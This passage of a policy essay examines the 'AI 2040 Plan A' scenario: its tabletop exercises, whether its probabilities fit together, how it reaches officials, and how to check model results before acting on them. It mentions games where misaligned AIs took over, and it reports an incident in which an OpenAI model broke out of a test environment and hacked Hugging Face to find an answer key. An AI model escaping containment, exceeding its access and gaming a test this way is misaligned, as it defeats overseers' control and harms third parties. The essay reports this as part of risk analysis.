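The group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. About ten of these began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and they went much better on average. They can't show how likely an agreement is, because the organizers assumed that both countries were interested in one. They also provide little evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned.

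The exercises exposed a weakness in one version of the plan. In about two games, governments restricted computing power without opening up research. Safety research made little progress, a new administration removed the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Two games are too few to estimate a probability, but enough to identify a problem worth preventing. Gan's comparison of pauses with and without safety research suggests the same weakness.

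#### Do the probabilities fit together?

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. A reply on the authors' behalf to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of objections, gives a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and more like 50% that the agreement dissolves or becomes much weaker by then.

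The 15% and the 50% are hard to reconcile. If the agreement fails half the time and there is no catastrophe when it holds, the risk after a failure can be at most 30%. If the risk is 5% when the agreement holds, the limit is 25%. Yet Kokotajlo thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not under present race conditions. The figures fit only if a few years of slower, more open research make a renewed race much safer, or if many of the failures are mild or come late. Kokotajlo expects some improvement from the extra research, but says only that it would leave the world no worse off than without a deal and maybe somewhat better.

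In the scenario, the agreement takes effect in 2029, and AI research would otherwise have been fully automated in 2030. When Kokotajlo discussed the plan in July, his own median for full automation was the end of 2028, so he gave the scenario's agreement only about an even chance of arriving in time. The 2030 date was the median of his co-author Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then approaching China. He changed his mind mostly because of feedback, but he also cites his timelines, since a breakthrough could come while the two countries are still negotiating.

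Plan A also makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to justify a long delay but easy enough for researchers to solve before the agreement breaks down, as the survey of objections notes. The survey adds that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and anything like it.

### Persuading readers and officials

Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group's goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, but on the Lawfare podcast he called the scenario a vehicle for conveying policy recommendations. The scenario probably does both. Writing a plan out year by year, which the group calls "scenario scrutiny", exposes steps that wouldn't work. It also makes an unlikely plan easier to imagine, especially when the government in the story takes the group's advice.

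Most people will read a much shorter version of the plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as a proposal to "slow everything down". That summary leaves out the 15% risk, the possible collapse of the agreement and the rapid economic growth that the authors expect during the slowdown.

Evidence that officials read these forecasts is easier to find than evidence that they acted on them. 80,000 Hours reports that Vice President Vance read AI 2027. A contributor to *AI 2040 Plan A thread* plausibly guesses that politicians' staff read the new scenario and that it makes its authors more likely to be asked for advice. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios for policymakers and prioritized those most relevant to policy. Officials can use such scenarios to test a plan, but not as a representative sample of what may happen.

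Events can change expectations about policy faster than models do. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for an answer key. According to Lawfare, the AI 2040 team then lowered its probability of Plan D from 30% to 20% and raised its probability of Plan A from 15% to 18%.

### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's critique of AI 2027 ended with practical advice. He had seen people make serious life decisions because of what he considered a shoddy toy model, and he recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. A published reply by someone who works on AI governance praised the technical criticism but disputed this conclusion.

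The reply argues that people who carry on as before are also betting on a model, an unstated one in which AI won't change much for a while. Someone who is extremely uncertain should allow a fair chance of AGI within a lifetime, and most people have done almost nothing to prepare for that. Even saving less or postponing children for a few years may be a reasonable precaution, because people can recover from it if AGI comes later.

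The reply adds that in policy work, there may be no plan that suits every possible arrival date for AGI. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first. A compromise between these plans could do badly whether AGI arrives early or late.

How much average risk reduction a compromise gives up depends on the problem. In the four-world example, with even odds on short and long timelines and no diminishing returns, splitting the money between delay and research lowers risk by about 1.73 points on average, a quarter of a point less than spending it all on delay. But if timelines turn out to be long, the split lowers risk by 1.35 points, while delay alone lowers it by only 0.45. A funder who is afraid of being badly wrong may accept the lower average for that protection.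 With diminishing returns, the split could even be the best choice on average.

The reply is right that people who have to decide now can't wait for a model that meets the standards of physics, but a flawed model can be worse than none. Suppose a funder's own judgement puts the chance of short timelines at 30%, which favours research, and a faulty forecast raises it to 60%, which favours delay. If the original judgement was right, switching from research to delay gives up 0.42 points of risk reduction. Even according to the reply, overreacting may do more harm than underreacting in governance, where advocates can lose credibility if a prediction fails.

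Decision-makers can also ignore a good warning. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese war game before the battle, the player commanding the Americans had a fleet waiting and wrecked the attackers. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know about the attack, but the Americans did know and had a fleet waiting. Funders can make this mistake less likely by writing down, before they run a model, which results would change their plans.

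### Checking a result before using it

In Gan's one-country comparison, compute quotas lower the chance of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points, more than any other rule. An official could use four checks to decide how much weight to give this result.

1. Find the break-even value. Quotas and a pause with continued safety research do about equally well if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumed. An official who finds that plausible has little reason to prefer quotas on safety grounds.

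2. Ask whether the ranking survives another structure. When Gan adds a rival country, quotas still help, but a joint pause does either much better or much worse than quotas, depending on whether the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. The official has to form a view on that before choosing.

3. Check whether the model represents the policy at all. In Gan's equations, companies spend the required share of compute on real safety research. A law that lets them relabel ordinary work as safety research is a different policy. The official also can't use these equations to decide how many auditors to hire, because they contain no auditors.

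4. Discount precision that the inputs lack. Quotas beat the pause by 3.8 points in a scenario whose 75% starting risk was only an example, so the official should treat the two as tied. Estimates of total risk need the same caution. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reports its total to two decimal places, but one input is a round 30% for the chance that people stop a rogue superintelligence in time. If the total is proportional to the remaining 70%, changing the 30% to 20% or 40% moves it to about 20% or 15%.

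An official with time for only one check should check whether the model represents the policy, because more accurate numbers can't make up for leaving the policy out.
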